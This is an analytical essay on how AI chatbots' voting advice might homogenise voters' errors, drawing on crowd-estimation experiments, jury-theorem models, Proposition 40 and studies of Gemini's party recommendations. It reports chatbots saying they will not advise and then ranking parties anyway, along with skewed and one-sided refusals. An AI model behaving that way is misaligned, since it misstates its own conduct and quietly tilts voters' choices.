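In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues tested how seeing other people's answers affects a group's estimates. They asked 144 students in Zurich to estimate six quantities, such as the length of the border between Switzerland and Italy, and paid them for accurate answers. The students worked in groups of 12 and answered each question five times. For some questions they saw the group's average after each round, for others they saw everyone's estimates, and for the rest they saw neither.

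Information about the others' answers made the estimates much more alike but did not make the group significantly more accurate. The true value also tended to end up near the edge of the group's range of estimates instead of the middle, and people became more confident without good reason.

A rule about averages helps to explain this result. If errors are squared, then:

error of the group's average = average error of its members − diversity of their estimates

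Suppose the reservoir will cost $100 million, and two people guess 80 and 140. Their average is 110, so its squared error is 100. Their own squared errors are 400 and 1,600, which average 1,000, and the diversity (the average squared distance of the guesses from 110) is 900. After hearing each other's guesses, they move to 100 and 120. Their average squared error falls to 200 and the diversity falls to 100. Each person's guess is now closer to the true cost, but the average of the two is still 110, so the group is no more accurate. The true cost is also now at the edge of their range instead of inside it. An outsider who saw the two estimates so close together might trust them more than before.

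The word "undermine" in the Zurich study's title is a little strong, since the groups' errors, if anything, declined slightly. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2014) calls the result surprising and cites an earlier experiment in which feedback about others' answers or arguments improved accuracy.

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, tested whether the pattern of influence matters. They randomly assigned people to a decentralized network, a centralized network or a control group, and compared their estimates of quantities, such as the calories in a dish, before and after they had seen others' answers. According to Northwestern University's *How does network structure influence the wisdom of crowds?*, the groups' estimates improved in the decentralized networks and got worse in the centralized ones.

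The conflicting findings may also depend on people's initial estimates. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalyzed four experiments with a total of 2,885 participants. The effect of social influence depended on the combination of how centralized the network was and how the initial estimates were distributed, so centralization alone doesn't determine whether a crowd's estimates get better or worse.

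A chatbot that advises millions of voters resembles the center of a centralized network, which in theory is a dangerous position. *Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks* (2025) cites a result that when people repeatedly average their opinions with those of their contacts, a large society converges on the truth only if nobody keeps a dominant influence. But the centralized experiments put ordinary participants at the center, whereas a chatbot may know considerably more about reservoirs than the average voter. The experiments are therefore better evidence that concentrated influence can harm a crowd than that chatbots will do so.

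Spiro looked for such harm among real forecasters on Metaculus, a website where people estimate the probability of future events. He took 179 questions that were open before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and checked whether the crowd's forecasts moved toward what the three models would have predicted after the release. They did, but they also moved toward the eventual outcomes. After accounting for this, Spiro found no significant influence from the models.

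This is weak evidence that crowds are safe. With so few questions, the study had only about a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. Spiro used the first forecast made after February 1, 2023, when ChatGPT had been public for barely two months. Metaculus forecasters were also much more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to copy a chatbot, unlike voters deciding the races at the bottom of a long ballot.

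### The objection that voters were never independent

Voters relied on the same newspapers, parties and rumors long before chatbots existed, so one could say that voters had no independence for chatbots to destroy. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call voter independence "notoriously violated". A secret ballot keeps people from copying each other in the voting booth, but their votes still have common causes, such as shared evidence or a shared way of thinking about a problem. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) gives advertising as another example, since many people respond to the same campaign.

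Assuming full independence leads to absurd confidence in narrow majorities. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that if 14 independent advisers are each right 70 percent of the time and split 8 to 6, the majority has an 84.5 percent chance of being right. For a given accuracy, this probability depends only on the margin in votes, not the size of the group. If voters were independent and each right 55 percent of the time, a measure that won by 20 votes out of 100,000 would have a 98 percent chance of being the right choice.

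Researchers have therefore looked for weaker assumptions than independence. Krishna Ladha (1992) allowed votes to be correlated but limited their average correlation. The limit can be very low. In the opinion leader model with p = 0.55 and an equally accurate adviser, the majority of a large electorate will still choose correctly when the adviser is wrong only if the correlation is below about 0.008, the square of the 9 percent threshold for the probability of following the adviser.

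In another approach, explained in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dietrich and Spiekermann treat votes as independent only after taking all their common causes into account. Sometimes those causes help voters, as when witnesses are honest, and sometimes they mislead them, making each voter more likely to be wrong than right. If helpful circumstances are more common than circumstances that mislead voters just as strongly, larger groups still do better than smaller ones, but even an enormous electorate is wrong whenever the shared evidence misleads it. For instance, if the evidence helps voters 90 percent of the time and misleads them 10 percent, the majority's reliability approaches but never exceeds 90 percent as the electorate grows.

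The objection refutes the claim that chatbots have broken a working jury theorem, but the number of shared sources still matters. In the electorate described earlier, p is 0.55, 12 percent of voters copy an adviser, and each adviser is right 80 percent of the time. If the voters who copy are spread evenly over ten local newspapers that err independently, the majority is wrong about four times in a million. If the same 12 percent all follow one assistant, the majority is wrong 20 percent of the time.

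Real newspapers are less independent than that, because they print the same wire stories and belong to the same chains. In a town whose only newspaper closed years ago, voters who now ask three different chatbots may have more separate sources than before.

### The objection that an adviser can correct a misled crowd

The jury theorem also implies that if each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, a larger electorate is more likely to choose wrongly. Voters could be in this position if a well-funded campaign has convinced most of them that the reservoir will cost twice as much as it will. Independent judgment then doesn't help, and voters might do better to copy a better-informed adviser.

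When p is below one half, a right adviser rescues a large majority if π + (1 − π)p is above one half, which means:

π > (0.5 − p) / (1 − p)

The adviser determines the result only if the deference rate is above 9 percent at p = 0.45, or above 17 percent at p = 0.40. Below those rates, the electorate is almost always wrong, whatever the adviser recommends. Above them, the electorate is right as often as the adviser, so an adviser that is right 80 percent of the time would raise the chance of a correct decision from almost zero to 80 percent.

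Voters rarely know which situation they are in, so a fair comparison has to cover both. Suppose that on 90 percent of questions the public evidence is good and p is 0.60, while on the other 10 percent it is misleading and p is 0.45. The assistant is wrong on 20 percent of questions. The table shows how often a large electorate decides correctly, depending on whether the assistant's mistakes are unrelated to the voters' or include every question on which the voters are misled:

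| Deference rate | Unrelated mistakes | Assistant also wrong whenever voters are misled |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 90% |
| 5% | 90% | 90% |
| 10% | 98% | 90% |
| 20% | 80% | 80% |

Moderate reliance on an assistant can thus be better than none. If 10 percent of voters follow its advice, they can tip a misled electorate toward the right answer but are too few to make a well-informed one choose wrongly. At 20 percent, they decide the outcome in both situations, so the electorate is right 80 percent of the time, as often as the assistant. The benefit of moderate reliance disappears if the assistant has learned the same misconceptions as the public.

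Spiro's forecasting data hint that this may happen. On questions that closed before ChatGPT's release, people and the three models tended to overestimate or underestimate the same categories of events, with a correlation of 0.87. Spiro concludes that the models inherited human biases from their training text. However, the correlation is based on only five categories, and it was slightly negative for questions that closed later.

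## When an election settles preferences and not facts

The jury theorem fits the reservoir example because everyone there wants the cheaper water, so one side has misjudged the costs. Voters who want different things can agree on every fact and still vote in opposite ways, and then there may be no correct result for a majority to find.

### Tracking truth or adding up preferences

Some theorists think that elections do have right answers. Christian List and Robert Goodin, whom *Pure Epistemic Proceduralism* quotes, wrote in 2001 that for people who hold this view, the aim of democracy is to "track the truth". Joshua Cohen gave a fuller definition in 1986, which Schwartzberg (2015) reproduces in *Epistemic Democracy and its Challenges*. Under this definition, a standard that doesn't depend on how anybody votes, such as justice or the common good, determines which decisions are correct. A vote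 expresses a belief about which policy meets that standard, and people revise their beliefs partly because other people's beliefs are evidence. Rousseau had drawn the awkward consequence in 1762 that a citizen who loses a vote has learned that they were mistaken about the general will.

One reason to hold this view is that fairness alone seems too little to ask of an election. A coin flip is fair, but David Estlund argues that a fair procedure may not be good enough if it is unlikely to produce a just outcome (quoted in Williams 2025, *Does this democracy work?*).

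The rival view is that a vote expresses what someone wants and an election adds up those preferences, so losing means only that a voter was outnumbered. The political scientist William Riker doubted that even the total means much, because voting procedures give unstable and ambiguous results. He thought the purpose of elections was to remove officials from office, which voters can do even if there is no popular will.

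Williams points out a practical problem with tracking the truth. We would need to know that an election was reliable to know whether its decision was just, but we would need to know which decisions were just to check that the election was reliable. Chemists once had the same problem with thermometers, because they needed an accurate thermometer to measure the temperature of water and needed to know the water's temperature to check the thermometer. It's hard to see how anyone could measure how often voters or an assistant are right on questions of justice, though it is easy to assume figures such as 55 percent for voters and 80 percent for an assistant.

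Schwartzberg's own proposal, "judgment democracy", keeps the idea that voters are making judgments but drops the independent standard. That seems a fair description of the way many people vote. Without that standard, however, there is nothing to score an assistant's advice against.

### One measure, two kinds of question

Most real contests involve both facts and values. Proposition 40, which Californians voted on in November 2026, would have imposed a one-time 5 percent tax on the net worth of residents with more than $1 billion. The measure reserved 90 percent of the money for health care and most of the rest for education and food assistance.

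What the tax would raise is a question of fact, though a hard one. The official analysis is in the California Secretary of State's *Proposition 40 Imposes One-Time Tax on Certain Taxpayers*, and the campaigns' claims are in the California Secretary of State's *Argument in Favor of Proposition 40* and the replies printed with it. The Hoover Institution's *Prop 40* gives a third estimate:

| Source | Raised by the tax | Income tax lost if billionaires leave |
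|---|---|---|
| Supporters | About $100 billion | Not mentioned |
| State legislative analyst | Tens of billions over several years | Possibly up to $1 billion a year |
| Hoover Institution | About $40 billion | Enough for a net loss of at least $25 billion |

The supporters' figure is 5 percent of the $2 trillion that California's billionaires own, so it allows for almost no avoidance or exempt property. At least six billionaires, who together own about $536 billion, announced that they were leaving before the residency deadline. Five percent of the remaining wealth is about $73 billion.

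The $25 billion loss that opponents cited in their ballot argument depends heavily on how one values the future, because the Hoover Institution treats the lost income tax as a stream that grows forever. The present value of such a stream is the annual loss divided by the gap between the discount rate and the growth rate. If the state loses $1 billion a year, the top of the legislative analyst's range, and the gap is 3 percentage points, the lost revenue is worth $33 billion today, and a tax that raises $40 billion leaves the state $7 billion ahead. If the gap is 1.5 points, the lost revenue is worth $67 billion and the state ends up $27 billion behind. Choosing a discount rate partly means choosing how much to spend on patients now at the expense of services later, so even the factual estimate includes a value judgment.

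Even if everyone accepted the analyst's numbers, they would still have to decide whether it is fair to tax fortunes that people have already built up, and whether health care for poorer Californians is worth the risk to future budgets. Ballotpedia's *California One Time Wealth Tax for State Funded Health Care Programs Initiative* quotes Representative Ro Khanna, a supporter, calling the tax "a matter of values". The Hoover Institution told voters that the better question was whether the state comes out ahead. That question is sensible, but someone who thinks extreme wealth corrupts politics might accept a net loss to reduce that wealth. An assistant that framed its answer around the Hoover Institution's question would have settled part of the dispute over values before giving any figures.

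Robert Swonger, an auto glass technician near Sacramento, told the Associated Press that he would like billionaires to have less money, but he didn't believe a tax on their wealth would work and planned to vote against the California measure (AP report carried by ABC News, *California voters reject measure to tax the wealth of billionaires*, 2026). The model in *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (Schoenebeck and Tao, 2021) can account for voters like him. It distinguishes predetermined voters, who prefer the same option whatever the facts are, from contingent voters, who would switch if the facts were different. The "majority wish" is the option most voters would prefer if they knew the facts.

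Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 percent of voters favor the tax regardless, 35 percent oppose it regardless, and 25 percent want it only if it pays off for the state. A majority then wants the tax if it pays off and opposes it if it doesn't. If it pays off, yes wins if more than 40 percent of the last group realize this. If it doesn't, no wins only if more than 60 percent of them realize that. In this electorate, an assistant that gave everyone too optimistic a forecast could change the outcome by misleading fewer people than one that was too pessimistic.

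The result of the vote on Proposition 40 doesn't show whether voters' preferences or their beliefs about the facts decided it. Voters rejected the measure but approved a tax on high incomes on the same ballot, according to LAist's *Tax the rich — sometimes. California voters sent mixed signals with ballot measures* (2026). They may have wanted the rich to pay more but doubted that this wealth tax would work, or they may have thought it fairer to tax income than wealth. Because the measure failed, nobody will learn how much it would have raised.

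### Congruence in place of correctness

When voters want different things, advice can still be right or wrong for each of them. Baurmann and Brennan, in *What Should the Voter Know?*, discuss the philosopher Alvin Goldman's idea of "core voter knowledge", which means knowing which candidate would best achieve the voter's own ends. Researchers can calculate congruence, the closeness of a voter's policy views to a party's, but it is a narrower standard because a party may share a voter's views and be bad at carrying them out.

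By this standard, shared advice does harm when it steers people away from the option that fits them, and helps when it informs them about where the parties stand. If every assistant wrongly reports that a party plans to cut pensions, the party will lose some natural supporters and gain some people who want pension cuts. Its vote total could stay the same even though both groups chose an option that fits them less well.

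In *What's the Point of Voting Advice Applications?*, Anderson and Fossen (2014) call the underlying idea the "matching model" and trace it to the view that democracy adds up people's preferences. The model assumes that people already know what they want and lack only information about the parties.

### What Gemini would have done for German voters

Atkinson and Saproza's study of the 2025 German election is a direct test of whether an assistant improves congruence. Their score multiplies the gap between voter and party on each of the three issues by its importance to the voter, and adds up the results as a negative number, so zero is a perfect match. Two differences between scores show what Gemini's advice was worth:

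congruence gained = score of the recommended party − score of the party the person voted for

congruence missed = score of the closest party − score of the recommended party

Many more respondents would have gained than lost by following Gemini. The average gain was 7.84 points, equal to moving about a point and a half closer on an issue of the highest importance.

The gains were largest among people who might be expected to know least about the parties. After accounting for which party people had voted for, the predicted gain was 43 percent higher for those with the lowest political interest than for those with the highest, and 32 percent higher for the least educated than for the most educated. Gender and social class made no significant difference. The larger gains among less interested and less educated people are encouraging, because traditional voting advice applications mostly attract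 educated people who already follow politics.

But the congruence score can't distinguish a voter who doesn't know where the parties stand from one who cares about something else. People who had voted for Die Linke or the BSW gained the most, 9 to 10 points more than otherwise similar Christian Democrat voters. Many BSW voters presumably liked the party's opposition to arming Ukraine, which wasn't one of the three issues. Moving them to a party closer to their views on taxes and climate would count as a gain, though they might well consider it a loss. Some of the extra gain for less interested voters could have the same explanation, if they tend to vote for a leader or out of loyalty.

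Gemini also recommended the AfD too often, and it named Die Linke for under 2 percent of respondents, compared with 5 percent by the expert formula. The average voter can gain even when the total is skewed in this way. Take an invented voter who sits at 7 on taxes, 9 on immigration and 8 on climate, with importance 3, 5 and 3:

| Party | Taxes | Immigration | Climate | Congruence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
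| The one the voter chose | 5 | 6 | 5 | −30 |
| The closest | 8 | 8 | 8 | −8 |
| The one the assistant names | 8 | 10 | 9 | −11 |

With this advice, the voter's match with their party improves by 19 points and falls only 3 points short of the best possible. If the assistant gives the same answer to a thousand people with these views, all of them end up with a much closer match than before, but the party that fits them best gets none of their votes. Gemini made most of its mistakes this way, by picking the wrong party on the correct side of politics.

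Advice that is slightly off for each voter can add up to a larger loss for a group. Anderson and Fossen note in *Voting Advice Applications and Political Theory* that one usual aim of these applications is a parliament that better reflects what the electorate thinks. German parties normally need 5 percent of the party vote, or three constituency seats, to get a share of the seats. Voters whom Gemini sent to the Social Democrats instead of Die Linke might each have given up little. But if everybody had followed such advice, Die Linke could have dropped out of parliament, and the people it fits best would have had to rely on a party that agrees with them less. At the rate voters follow chatbot advice today, the effect would be far smaller.

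Atkinson and Saproza offer several explanations for the skew and can't choose between them. Gemini may rate the Christian Democrats as more moderate on immigration than the experts do, which would push voters who want strict immigration policy toward the AfD but wouldn't explain the neglect of Die Linke. It may favor parties that take the voter's side emphatically over parties whose positions are only close to the voter's, but that should have helped Die Linke too, and it didn't. The AfD's greater prominence in the training text would explain both the skew toward the AfD and the neglect of Die Linke, although prominence was a poor guide to chatbots' favorites in other countries.

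It is unclear how far these findings extend. The study covers three issues and one model. It also gave Gemini the voters in batches of 20, as rows of a table with an empty column to fill in, because separate requests would have taken too long. Gemini's answer for one voter might therefore depend on the other 19. A second run produced the same party shares, which rules out chance but not an effect of the batch format, since both runs used it. Real users rarely put their opinions on a scale from 1 to 11, and an assistant may remember things about them unrelated to taxes.

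### Fewer reasons to argue with

Uniform advice might impoverish public argument even if every vote matched the voter's views perfectly. Deliberative theorists, who hold that democracy consists mainly of citizens reasoning together, don't treat people's existing preferences as final. Anderson and Fossen explain that, on this view, voting well means taking part in a shared attempt to solve problems, which may change what one wants. The philosopher Cristina Lafont writes in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that the only road to better outcomes runs through citizens "changing one another's hearts and minds", a passage quoted in *Juridicocratic Shortcuts to the Long Participatory Road of Democracy?*, a review of the book.

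Citizens can do that only if they have different things to tell each other. In an argument about Proposition 40, a nurse might know which emergency rooms are close to shutting, an accountant might know how owners value private companies, and someone else might object to a residency date that had passed before the vote. Aristotle similarly said of a crowd judging music and poetry that "some appreciate one part, some another". These differences also matter to people who want elections to track the truth. Hélène Landemore, whom Williams cites, argues that a group of people who think differently often does better than a group of very smart people who think alike.

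Suppose 20 considerations bear on the tax and ten neighbors each know three of them, picked at random. Together they know about 16. If all ten ask an assistant, learn the same six and bring nothing else to the conversation, each has twice as many considerations as before, but the group has only six instead of about 16.

One reply is that informed voters argue better. Someone who has never heard of the legislative analyst's estimate can't do much with either side's slogans. Ordinary political talk also falls well short of Lafont's ideal. *The Possibility of Democratic Participation*, a critique of Lafont's book, observes that citizens are often quite ignorant of politics and seem to decide for weak reasons. They also already rely on others, which *Political Deference* describes as the option open to voters who can't meet the demanding standard of being well informed. An assistant that replaces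 a half-remembered television ad probably displaces little reasoning.

In the example, the reply works if the neighbors add the assistant's six considerations to their own three, because together they would know about 17. It fails if they stop mentioning their own considerations, perhaps because the assistant's list looks complete. The BallotBot experiment showed that a chatbot can improve people's knowledge of a measure, but that is compatible with either outcome.

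California's official voter guide already gives all voters the same arguments for and against each proposition, but those arguments are openly partisan. Named people sign them, opponents answer them on the same page, and a notice at the bottom warns that no official agency has checked them for accuracy. A reader who distrusts the teachers' union or the nurses' union knows which claims to discount. An AI assistant's summary is easier to read because it usually merges the two sides into one voice, but that also makes it harder to dispute.

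It also matters whether people ask for facts or for a verdict. *Political testimony* (2019) argues that taking someone's word on the question being voted on conflicts with the democratic value of being able to justify decisions to each other, but that relying on experts for information does not. A voter who supports the tax because Claude recommended it can't give a neighbor much of a reason, whereas one who learned from Claude that the tax might raise tens of billions can cite that figure, and the neighbor can dispute it. Lafont (2020), in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, similarly distinguishes political, reflective and informational blind deference. Assistants usually give reasons with a recommendation, so many users could justify their votes by repeating those reasons, though they might all give the same justification.

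Congruence scores can't detect this problem, because they take the voter's views as given. Suppose a voter has no opinion on the billionaire tax, and the assistant's answer is all about revenue. The voter may then see the measure as a question of revenue, and a recommendation based on revenue will fit those views perfectly. Another assistant could have emphasized fairness and recommended the opposite vote, and its recommendation would have fit the voter's resulting views equally well.

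## What could reduce the problem, and what each remedy costs

Remedies for uniform voting advice can reduce deference (the share of votes that follow an assistant), reduce the tilt of the recommendations, or make assistants less likely to be wrong together. Halving either the deference rate or the tilt halves the shift in the vote totals. Making assistants less alike lets their tilts partly cancel. If the followers were spread evenly over five assistants that each tilt by 30 points, and a separate coin toss decided whether each one favored yes or no, all five would lean the same way on only one measure in 16. The net tilt would average about 11 points.

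A remedy can fix one problem and leave another in place. For example, an assistant can give supporters and opponents of a bond equal space and still tell everyone the same wrong figure for its cost.

### Refusing to advise

If an AI assistant never recommends a party or candidate, voters have no recommendation to follow. Google came close to this in 2024, when it restricted Gemini's election answers worldwide. According to TechCrunch, Gemini responded to questions about parties, candidates or politicians with a preset message.

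By 2026 the big companies had moved away from blanket refusals. In June, *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) found that Gemini and Google's AI Mode answered election questions, although Google's ordinary search results still omitted AI-generated text on elections. In September, *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) described Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude as increasingly answering questions about the midterms.

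The companies now rely on outside data for questions about voting procedure. ChatGPT takes registration rules, deadlines and voting locations from Democracy Works, a nonprofit that compiles them with election officials, according to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026). Claude shows a banner linking to the same nonprofit's TurboVote site, according to Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026). Richardson (2026), in *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections*, names Democracy Works as a source for Gemini and Google's AI search too. An error in that database could therefore reach users of all three companies. That seems an acceptable risk for questions with a single right answer, since election officials can spot and correct the error.

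These arrangements may also make AI answers more likely to mention official election sites. In early 2026, States United found that ChatGPT mentioned a state's official site in only 39 percent of its answers, and Google's AI summaries did so in 56 percent. Both mentioned it much more often when asked where to vote, probably because they couldn't answer without the voter's address and had to send people to the official lookup tool.

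The rules on advice are vaguer. OpenAI wants ChatGPT to be "objective by default", with the user in control. The company bans political ads for this election cycle and doesn't let campaigns use its products to mass-produce messages for or against a candidate or ballot measure. Anthropic trains Claude to treat different political viewpoints with equal depth and instructs it not to offer "unsolicited political opinions", KnowTechie reports. Grok's maker had published no policy for the midterms by early November. Bernard cites a report in the San Francisco Standard that Grok would readily endorse candidates.

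Assistants that refuse to give voting advice often end up giving it. According to Bot Mutiny, Grok first told NPR's reporters that it couldn't and wouldn't tell them whom to vote for, then answered a follow-up with "a simple, quick list". Tim Chambers of Dewey Square Group, a consulting firm that studies chatbots' election answers, says the firm's researchers call these "leaky refusals". Abdiaziz Ahmed of the Brennan Center argues that if companies have a rule against endorsing candidates, "it has to work every time".

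Refusing to give voting advice but then giving it anyway may be worse than not refusing at all. In Hungary, ChatGPT and Gemini often said that they couldn't advise and then ranked the parties, and Simon suggests that the cautious opening might make the rest of the answer seem more trustworthy. A refusal that voters can get around also stops only those who don't persist. Suppose it makes half of the people who ask give up, but only a quarter of those who would have followed the advice. A deference rate of 2 percent would then fall to 1.5 percent rather than 1 percent.

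A refusal that worked every time would create a different problem, because it would withhold help mainly in judicial races and on ballot measures, where voters have the least other information. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that over 5 percent of American conversations with Claude on Election Day concerned elections or voting, about ten times the share that Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) gives for a week in September. Most of these users wanted information, but they were much more likely to ask for help with the decision itself when the vote was on judges or ballot measures. Without that help, some would skip the contest or pick the first name on the list. If the rest all moved to the one assistant that still answered, their advice would come from a single source.

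Brazil tried to close that escape route in March 2026, when its Superior Electoral Tribunal banned chatbot voting advice altogether. Erikson objects that the ban gives up the main benefit of chatbots, their ability to adapt to each person's level of knowledge and interest. The German data support this objection, since the least interested and least educated voters stood to gain most from Gemini's recommendations. A ban also has to distinguish comparing candidates from recommending one, which is hard once a voter has said what they care about.

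### Testing for political bias

Companies that let their assistants discuss politics have tried to show that the answers don't favor a side. OpenAI's test, announced in October 2025, uses about 500 questions on 100 topics, worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. According to Bernard, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 did better than its earlier models but still had room to improve.

Anthropic followed in November 2025 with a test that anyone can download and run. It gives a model requests from opposite sides of an issue and compares the answers. A model that defends one position at length and gives the other a single sentence scores poorly. Anthropic's two leading models scored 94 and 95 percent at the time, and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66 percent. In April 2026 Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 scored 95 and 96 percent, and by October the company reported 99 percent for its newest models.

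*Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), by the machine-run news site The Stochastic Parrot, describes a small outside check. The site wrote 36 pairs of opposite requests and had a model from another company judge the answers. The two Claude models it tested were even-handed on 34 to 36 of the pairs. This result is reassuring but imprecise, because even a perfect score on 36 pairs is compatible with a true rate of about 90 percent. In repeated tests, the site found stronger signs of uneven treatment in OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna than in Claude, for which it retested only one pair.

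None of these scores measures tilt. A model can write equally good essays for and against a wealth tax and still tell 80 percent of undecided voters to oppose it. Tests built on pairs of opposing views are also better suited to countries with two main parties than to those with several. The chatbots in the Dutch test recommended one party on the left and one on the right, so they might well have passed a left-right test even though they almost never recommended the Christian democrats to Christian democratic voters. Measuring tilt would require asking the assistant for recommendations that the companies would prefer it not to give.

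Both companies' tests also penalize a model for declining to discuss a political topic. Bernard doubts that refusal is a sign of bias and connects the penalty with complaints from the American right about censorship. Refusal would be biased if a model refused one side more often than the other, as GPT-5 Mini did with Japanese voters who wanted fewer foreign workers. But a model that refused everyone at the same rate would also lose points, despite favoring neither side.

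Outsiders who write their own test to a different standard can reach a very different verdict. Bloomberg Law reported Forum AI's 90 percent failure rate, which covered Claude too, within a month of Anthropic's scores of 95 and 96 percent. The results don't contradict each other, because Forum AI judged more than bias.

Even a chatbot with a flawless score would show millions of people one company's idea of balance. Suppose that idea is to give two arguments for a measure and two against, at equal length. If one side has five good arguments and the other has one, readers will think the case is closer than it is. When a newspaper's editors choose how to balance arguments, readers of other papers see a different choice. An AI company can change its choice for all its users at once, and Anthropic updated Claude's default instructions on voting advice shortly before the midterms.

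### Starting from the voter's priorities

An assistant could also reduce tilt by asking about the voter's views before it answers. In *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor*, Hall describes asking GPT-5.4 about a congressional race in Florida. The model declined to recommend anyone, explained what was on the ballot, and offered to compare the parties' positions with his values. He considers this a clear improvement on earlier models but finds that it leaves a confused voter with a tidy list of what candidates say about themselves.

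Hall thinks a good adviser would take the voter's values as given but check the candidates' claims against their records. It would also separate disputes about facts from disputes about values, and admit when it knows too little, which matters most in local races. A reader commented on his essay that if a voter's stated priority fits three candidates equally well, the assistant should ask about other issues on which those three differ. Such questions would have helped in the Japanese experiment, where each voter stated at most one opinion.

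Checking candidates' records could make an assistant's advice more accurate but also make voters' errors more alike, a drawback that Hall's essay doesn't discuss at length. An assistant that only repeats campaign promises passes on each candidate's version of the facts. One that judges whether a rent proposal would work gives every user the same judgment, which helps if it is right but spreads a single mistake if it is wrong.

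Hall has also built a prototype that lets users write the assistant's principles and see how the advice changes. People who use it can define neutrality for themselves instead of relying on the company's definition. The commenter guessed that 95 percent of voters haven't thought the issues through clearly enough to benefit from such a tool. Most people would presumably keep the default principles, so the company would still shape the advice nearly everyone gets.

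The assistant could also hand the matching over to a voting advice application. Simon recommends that assistants refer voters to these applications or to official election sites. These applications can handle the demand. Hall notes that StemWijzer had nearly 7 million users in the week before the 2017 Dutch election and Wahl-O-Mat had over 21 million in 2021.

However, sending everybody to Wahl-O-Mat would give voters fewer separate advisers, since they would all depend on one formula and one list of statements. Voters would still share a common source, but it would be public rather than hidden, so critics could find a mistake in the formula before the election, which they can't easily do with a chatbot. The change therefore seems worthwhile where such an application exists, though there usually isn't one for a community college board race or a parcel tax.

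A chatbot could also interview the voter and fill in the questionnaire for them. That might attract people who would never click through 38 statements, but the chatbot would have to turn conversation into answers. Someone who complains that rents are too high hasn't said whether they support rent control. If the chatbot always assumes that they do, it reintroduces the tilt before the formula is applied.

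### Assistants confined to official material

A chatbot that answers only from an approved text can't pick up a slant from random websites. BallotBot, which Ash and colleagues tested in California in 2024, answered only from passages that its software looked up in the official voter guide. It ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model that is now well out of date.

The researchers randomly gave participants either BallotBot or a web version of the guide to use during a five-question quiz about one proposition. Two easy questions had answers in the first pages of the guide, and both groups got about 82 percent of these right. The three harder questions required reading further. On these, BallotBot's users scored 89 percent, compared with 76 percent for the guide's readers, and answered about 10 percent faster.

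BallotBot's users were about half as likely to feel sure of a wrong answer. The researchers take this to mean that users judged their own knowledge better, but it may just be because these users gave fewer than half as many wrong answers to the harder questions.

The chatbot also made people more curious. When participants could look into a question of their own, without being paid for a right answer, those with BallotBot spent about 44 seconds on it and those with the guide about 25, though BallotBot's users were no more likely to find the answer. At the end, 12 percent of BallotBot's users clicked through to another proposition, compared with 7 percent of the guide's readers.

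Little of this lasted. A week later, both groups did equally well on another quiz without their tools. Only about one in seven had gone back to the chatbot or the guide in the meantime. Those who had returned to BallotBot remembered more facts than other BallotBot users, while those who had returned to the guide wrote better explanations of their votes than other guide readers. People chose whether to return, so returning may not have caused either difference. Still, the pattern fits the worry that a chatbot can teach people facts without helping them argue.

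The quiz probably makes BallotBot look somewhat more useful than it is. Users pasted the survey's question into the chatbot in about 35 percent of their messages, so the experiment partly measured how well the software could look things up. But voters also want to look things up, and they don't need to remember a fiscal estimate after mailing their ballots.

Confining an assistant to one text also limits what voters can learn. BallotBot had no answer to about 11 percent of messages, often because the guide didn't cover the subject. Claude's answer about the Peralta parcel tax mentioned that a contractor had paid for half of the yes campaign, which a voter guide wouldn't include. Whoever writes the official text also gains influence. California's guide includes signed arguments from both sides, but a less scrupulous government could write a guide that favors its own measure, and a confined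 assistant would repeat it.

A broader set of approved sources might avoid some of these problems. Stanford Impact Labs plans to test VoteMate, a nonprofit's assistant that works alongside the voter's ballot and draws on Democracy Works, Ballotpedia, Congress.gov and similar nonpartisan sources. The researchers also plan to compare it with leading general-purpose models on accuracy, neutrality and which questions each will answer.

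### Asking several assistants

Voters can ask a second assistant without waiting for companies or governments to act. This works well if the assistants make independent mistakes, but their disagreement can be unsettling. Sasahara and colleagues calculated how often a panel of advisers looks divided to the person consulting it. They define a panel as divided when at least two advisers take each side of a yes-or-no question.

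Take 20 independent advisers who are each right 90 percent of the time. All 20 are right with probability 0.9²⁰, or 12 percent, and exactly one is wrong with probability 20 × 0.1 × 0.9¹⁹, or 27 percent. That leaves about 61 percent of questions on which at least two advisers dissent, although the majority is almost certain to be right. The same calculation for other panels gives:

| Each adviser's accuracy | Number of advisers | Majority is right | At least two on each side |
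|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 99% | 8% |
| 90% | 20 | over 99.999% | 61% |
| 70% | 5 | 84% | 44% |
| 70% | 20 | 97% | 99% |

If each adviser is right less than 80 percent of the time, a large enough panel is more likely to split visibly than to produce a correct majority. This happens at 14 advisers if each is right 70 percent of the time, and at six if each is right 60 percent.

Few voters will consult 20 chatbots, but the effect appears with only three. If each is right 90 percent of the time, one will disagree with the other two on 27 percent of questions, and in those cases the two that agree will be right 90 percent of the time. A voter who skips these questions, thinking the disagreement means nobody knows, ignores advice that is usually right. Sasahara and colleagues cite an experiment with panels of AI advisers in which a single dissenter made people less likely to conform, while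 wider disagreement confused them.

Agreement between real chatbots is the bigger danger, because their errors are correlated and voters tend not to allow for this. Sasahara and colleagues cite experiments in which individuals and small groups often treated related evidence as independent. Someone who hears the same claim about a bond from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini may count three confirmations when all three drew on the same web page. A second opinion can then make the voter more confident without making the vote more likely to be right.

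Unusually high agreement among assistants could be a warning sign. If three assistants are each right 90 percent of the time and make their errors independently, all three should agree on 73 percent of yes-or-no questions. If researchers found that they agreed on 88 percent, that would suggest shared errors, but the researchers would first have to rule out other explanations, such as a test with many easy questions.

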